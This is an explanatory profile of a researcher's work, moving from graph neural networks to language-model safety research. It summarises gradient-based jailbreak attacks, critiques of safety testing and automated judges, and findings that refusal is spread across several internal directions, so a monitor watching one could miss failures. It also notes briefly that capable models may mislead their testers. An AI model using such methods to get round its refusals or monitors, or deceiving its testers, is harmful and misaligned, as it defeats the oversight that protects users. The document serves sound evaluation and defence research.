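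For directed graphs, Geisler and colleagues reused the magnetic Laplacian. They also pointed out a weakness of transformers that rely on positional encodings. In an undirected chain of five nodes with the features A, B, C, D and A, an encoding that depends only on the graph's shape gives both ends the same numbers. Both ends also have the feature A, so the transformer can't tell the end next to B from the end next to D. Geisler and colleagues think this weakness may matter less for directed graphs.

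They also tested the network on text-like sequences, treating each one as a chain. The network had to find where a key had appeared earlier and return the value that followed it. On sequences of 30,000 tokens, it was right 97% of the time, compared with 32% for a transformer with memory-saving attention and 100% for Hyena, a model built for long sequences. In *Spatio-Spectral Sequence Processing*, Kostin, Geisler and colleagues build on this approach by adding a spectral branch to sequence models. They report consistent gains, but only on some datasets.

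### Flows through pipes and streets

Some graph data describe the edges, such as the flow of water through pipes. If 1.3 litres per second flow through a pipe from A to B, the value is 1.3 when the reference direction is A to B and −1.3 when it is B to A. The pipe's diameter is the same in both cases. A neural network should therefore flip the sign of the flow when someone reverses the reference direction, and keep the diameter unchanged. An edge may also be one-way, like a pipe with a valve or a one-way street.

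In *Graph Neural Networks for Edge Signals* (2024), Fuchsgruber, Poštuvan and colleagues, with Geisler as last author, built EIGN, a network that handles both kinds of value and both kinds of edge. They say it extends the magnetic Laplacian from nodes to edges, and they cite the DeepMind paper for using that Laplacian in encodings. The reference direction of a two-way edge is arbitrary, so the network must give consistent answers whichever direction the user picks. For one-way edges, they set the reference direction to the permitted one and mark it with a complex angle.

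On four city road networks, EIGN predicted traffic flows from features such as speed limits. Its error in Winnipeg was 0.101, compared with 0.132 for the best alternative, but in Anaheim the gap was negligible, at 0.090 and 0.091. Removing the complex angles more than tripled the error in Anaheim. It made almost no difference in Chicago, as one would expect from a dataset with no one-way edges. EIGN also had the lowest error in predicting currents in electrical circuits. The circuits are simulated, and although the road maps are real, the traffic flows are computed solutions to a traffic problem, so these results don't show how well EIGN would predict measured traffic.

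EIGN passes information only between edges that meet at a node. Fuchsgruber and colleagues suggest using the method from the spatio-spectral paper to pass information between edges that are farther apart.

### Graph wavelets

Wavelets are filters that pick out variation at a particular scale, such as differences between neighbours or between whole regions of a graph. Most earlier wavelet networks approximated these filters with polynomials of the Laplacian, which have the same limited reach as message passing. Guerranti and colleagues cite the proof from the spatio-spectral paper as the most fundamental reason these approximations fall short. Like that paper, their method combines a local polynomial with a global part built from a few eigenvectors.

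They tested two versions on the peptide function benchmark. The version that satisfies a rule from wavelet theory, which guarantees that the original signal can be recovered, scored 70.5, compared with 60.2 for the earlier network that also satisfies it. The version without the rule scored 72.2, compared with 69.7 for the best earlier wavelet network. Removing the global part lowered the score by 3.3%, and removing the local part by only 0.2%, so nearly all of the benefit on this task came from the eigenvectors. The spatio-spectral network had already reached 73.1 on the same benchmark, so the argument for wavelets depends more on their theoretical guarantees than on accuracy.

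## How did he move to language models, and what do his papers say about safety tests?

Geisler's first paper on attacking language models came out in February 2024, while he was still at TUM. In that paper and a second one a year later, he and his co-authors found that small open models were easier to manipulate than standard tests suggested. He then co-wrote a broader criticism of safety testing, arguing that many tests are too small and inconsistent to show which defences work. He and his co-authors also warned about automated judges. In 2026, some of his co-authors found that several common judges did little better than chance on answers produced by attacks.

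### From graphs to chatbots

A jailbreak is an attack that gets around a chatbot's training to refuse harmful requests. In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) found that their jailbreak could match the strongest existing method with as little as a tenth of the computation. They cite Geisler's graph attacks as earlier successes of the same general approach. As with large graphs, reducing the computation mattered because it makes it practical to test more cases and to train models on the results.

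Geisler also brought his concern about weak tests to language models. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found that an adaptive attack succeeded about twice as often as the usual kind on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. They cite the re-test of seven graph defences as earlier evidence that a system looks safer than it is when it is tested with attacks not adapted to it.

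All the models in the two papers were open models from 2023 and 2024, with two to eight billion parameters. The success rates are therefore weak evidence about the systems people use at the end of 2026.

### Work with Google

Google partly funded the 2024 paper, and its co-author Johannes Gasteiger gave a Google address. The Technical University of Munich lists him among the alumni of Günnemann's group, so the collaboration may have started through him. Gasteiger had moved to Anthropic by February 2025, when the second attack paper appeared. Google partly funded that paper too, and Vincent Cohen-Addad of Google Research joined as a co-author.

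Both men also worked with Geisler on a study of how models represent refusal, which Google Research funded. Geisler's only documented internship at Google was at DeepMind in 2022, and there is no public record of an internship with Gasteiger.

### Should researchers publish attacks?

In the 2024 paper's ethics statement, Geisler and colleagues acknowledged that real attackers especially want efficient methods like theirs, but they expected the benefits to outweigh the risks. The attack needs white-box access, so outsiders cannot apply it directly to assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the team did not test it on them. Developers have that access to their own models and can use the attack to find weaknesses or train more robust versions.

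This argument works better for closed models than for open ones, which anyone can download and inspect. The 2025 paper says that the biggest risk lies with open models. It cites cybersecurity as a precedent, where researchers usually disclose a weakness so that developers can fix it. However, the developer of an open model can fix only the next version, because copies already downloaded don't change. Attacks built on one model can also work on others, as Andy Zou and colleagues reported in 2023.

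However, anyone who has a model's parameters can also retrain it to drop its safeguards, so a published attack adds less to what they can do than it might seem. The case for publishing seems sound for the small models in these papers, though it would be weaker for an open model that could do serious damage.

### Too few prompts

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) examines the whole testing process. Geisler's co-authors included Günnemann and Leo Schwinn, another member of the Munich group. The paper later appeared at ICML 2026 as a position paper, a format for arguing a point of view. It compares language models with image recognition, where a decade of work on robustness has left the problem largely unsolved, partly because faulty tests made it hard to see which defences worked. Beyer and colleagues expect language models to be harder still, since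 tests cost more and involve more steps.

A typical test starts with a list of harmful requests. Researchers run an attack on each, collect the model's answers and count how many are harmful. Most public lists contain only 100 to 500 requests, and researchers often use only part of a list. One of the paper's examples is Geisler's own 2024 paper, which used 100 requests.

With so few requests, chance has a large effect. If an attack succeeds on a share *p* of *n* prompts, the 95% margin of error is roughly

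$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a 50% success rate, this gives a margin of about 7 percentage points with 200 prompts and 14 with 50. So with 50 prompts, one attack could score 50% and another 60% even if they were equally good. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts. The real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives, because the formula assumes that the prompts are a fair sample of what users ask.

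Beyer and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues, which reported that OpenAI's o1 was better than existing models at refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Beyer's group estimated the results on public datasets from a chart and compared o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last column below gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models were equally good. Researchers usually want this probability to be under 5%.

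| Test | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, scored by an automated judge | 87.5% | 78.9% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests, scored by people | 92% | 90% | 38% |
| Harmless requests | 92.8% | 88.8% | 12% |

The gap on harmless requests could easily be due to chance. The gap on harmful requests looked reliable when an automated judge scored the responses, but not when people did, because the judge had been harsher on Claude than on o1. Beyer and colleagues still accept the original paper's conclusion, but only because Guan and colleagues also used larger internal datasets.

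The lists also consist mostly of short, repetitive requests in English, so a model can do well on them and still fail in a longer conversation or another language. Some lists include questions about drugs that are illegal in only some countries, and developers disagree about whether a model should answer these. Beyer and colleagues would keep only requests that most developers want refused, so that a test measures how well a model follows its developer's rules and leaves aside what those rules should be. A model may also have been trained on prompts much like those in the test, which makes it look more robust than it is.

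Many papers on defences don't report how often the model refuses harmless requests, such as "How do I stab a balloon to make it pop?", even though a model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score. Adversarial training on graphs has the same problem, because a network could become robust by ignoring the graph.

### Attacks and answers

Small differences in software can change a test's result. Beyer and colleagues ran one well-known attack on one model with several reasonable versions of the code, and the attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Papers also compare attacks that used very different amounts of computing time, so a method may look better simply because it ran longer.

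Many automated attacks try to make a model produce one prescribed wording, so a model that naturally phrases its answers differently looks safer than it is. Some defences train models against that same wording. One of these defences resisted such attacks fairly well but remained vulnerable to an attack that worked differently.

Most tests also use greedy generation, in which the model always picks the most likely next token and so gives one fixed answer to each prompt. Chatbots normally choose their words partly at random. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt 1% of the time, a greedy test will probably miss it, but a user who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. In their 2025 paper, Geisler and colleagues also scored only the greedy answer, and they list this as a limitation.

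Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a harmless answer will be counted as harmful. Reading thousands of answers takes a lot of work, so researchers usually rely on an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether another model's answer is harmful. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, an attack that produces 100 harmless answers has a 63% chance of counting as a success. Beyer and colleagues therefore want papers to separate attacks that get many tries from those that get one.

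Researchers use different judges, and some don't report which. Beyer and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing two popular judges, from the HarmBench and StrongREJECT benchmarks, on about 5.27 million answers from 25 models under ten attacks. StrongREJECT's judge uses a stricter definition of success, so a steady gap was to be expected, but the gap varied widely. It reached 24% for some models and 25% for some attacks, which is enough to change which model looks safest. Nobody had labelled the answers by hand, so the comparison couldn't show which judge was right.

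### What they recommend

Beyer and colleagues call for larger public datasets, with a small fixed subset of each for quick experiments and the full set for main claims. They suggest releasing new prompts regularly, perhaps every quarter, so that models can't have trained on them. Papers should report margins of error, document their software, and compare attacks at equal effort or equal success. They also recommend sampling several answers per prompt, using more than one judge, and checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence. They want reviewers to reject papers that ignore these standards.

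They also present the counterargument that small tests are quick, use few resources, and are good enough when the effect is large. That is a fair point about Geisler's 2025 attack. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate rose from 35% to 73% with 200 prompts, far more than chance would explain. However, using more prompts doesn't reduce the errors of a biased judge.

Another objection is that image generation advanced rapidly despite flawed measures of quality. That comparison seems weaker for safety, because anyone can see that a generated picture is bad, but a poor defence looks fine until somebody runs a strong attack on it.

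### How reliable are the judges?

Judges matter especially for the 2025 attack, because it uses a judge's scores to guide its search. It may therefore find answers that the judge wrongly rates as harmful. Geisler and colleagues acknowledged that the judge's shortcomings affect their method, but wrote that "we do not observe systematic issues" and pointed to randomly chosen examples.

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, by Schwinn and others, followed in March 2026 with a much larger check. *Leo Schwinn*, his page at the Montreal research institute Mila, lists Moritz Ladenburger, Tim Beyer and Günnemann as co-authors, but not Geisler. The researchers ran five attack methods, including the one from Geisler's 2025 paper, on four open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They kept the answers that StrongREJECT's judge had flagged as harmful and collected 6,642 human labels for them, 2,370 from the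 team itself and 4,272 from people it hired.

People rated only 1,437 of the flagged answers, about 22%, as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) The researchers then tested four other judges on a selection that was half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On average, the judges did only slightly better. For answers that Geisler's method had drawn from a Llama model, one judge had a 48% chance of scoring a random harmful answer above a random harmless one, slightly worse than guessing.

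*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying an attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. If an attack has a reported success rate of 80% and people confirm that a quarter of the flagged answers are harmful, the corrected rate is 20%. In one comparison, the correction moved the attack with the highest reported success rate to last place.

The near-chance accuracy applies only to answers that one judge had already flagged, because the researchers labelled no others. This left out the many plain refusals that judges presumably recognise easily. The researchers also couldn't measure how many harmful answers the first judge had missed. But success rates are counts of flagged answers, so wrongly flagged answers inflate them.

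The audit used different models from the 2025 attack paper, and its labels can't be used to recalculate that paper's figures. Still, it makes the statement about systematic issues hard to rely on. A month after the attack paper, Geisler co-wrote a paper with Beyer and colleagues that gave better advice, recommending that about 100 answers be checked by hand. The audit supports that recommendation more than the one to use several judges, because judges often made the same mistakes. On some requests they agreed almost unanimously while contradicting the human labels.

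Newer judges may be better. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models comply with requests that violate research integrity, the verdicts of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each matched the majority of three human raters on about 91% of answers. Agreement was lowest for covert requests, where the raters also disagreed with each other most. This was an easier test of the judges in one respect, because the sample wasn't limited to answers that a judge had already flagged. It also didn't include attacks that use a judge's scores to guide their search.

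### How models represent refusal

Beyer and colleagues also mention that capable models may learn to mislead their testers. If so, it would help to examine a model's internals as well as its answers. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), including Geisler, did this for refusal in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*.

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers, with 1,536 entries in one of the smaller models they tested and 5,120 in a larger one. A direction is a fixed pattern of changes to this list, such as raising the third number and lowering the tenth. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues had reported that a single direction controls refusal. Strengthening it made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them answer harmful ones.

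Wollschläger and colleagues found that refusal is more complicated, with cones of directions that cause it. On a map, if north, east and every direction between them caused refusal, these directions would form a two-dimensional cone. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, and larger models seemed to support more dimensions.

All the directions in a cone might still belong to one mechanism. Even two directions at right angles can influence each other because later layers mix the numbers, and the experiments confirmed that removing one could weaken the other in later layers. The authors therefore used a stricter definition, counting two directions as independent only if removing either one leaves the strength of the other unchanged in every layer. They found several directions that came close to meeting it. In one model, removing several of these together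 weakened refusal more than removing one, as one would expect if they belonged to separate mechanisms. Changing only the prompt could also suppress one of the directions, so the effect doesn't depend on editing the model's internal numbers.

A safety monitor that tracks a single direction could therefore miss a failure that involves another. The authors caution that they used the same target answers to search for every direction, so they may have missed other mechanisms, and that refusal may also depend on parts of the model they didn't find. They still needed a judge to measure how often a model stopped refusing, and they used StrongREJECT's, which had flagged all the answers in the 2026 audit.
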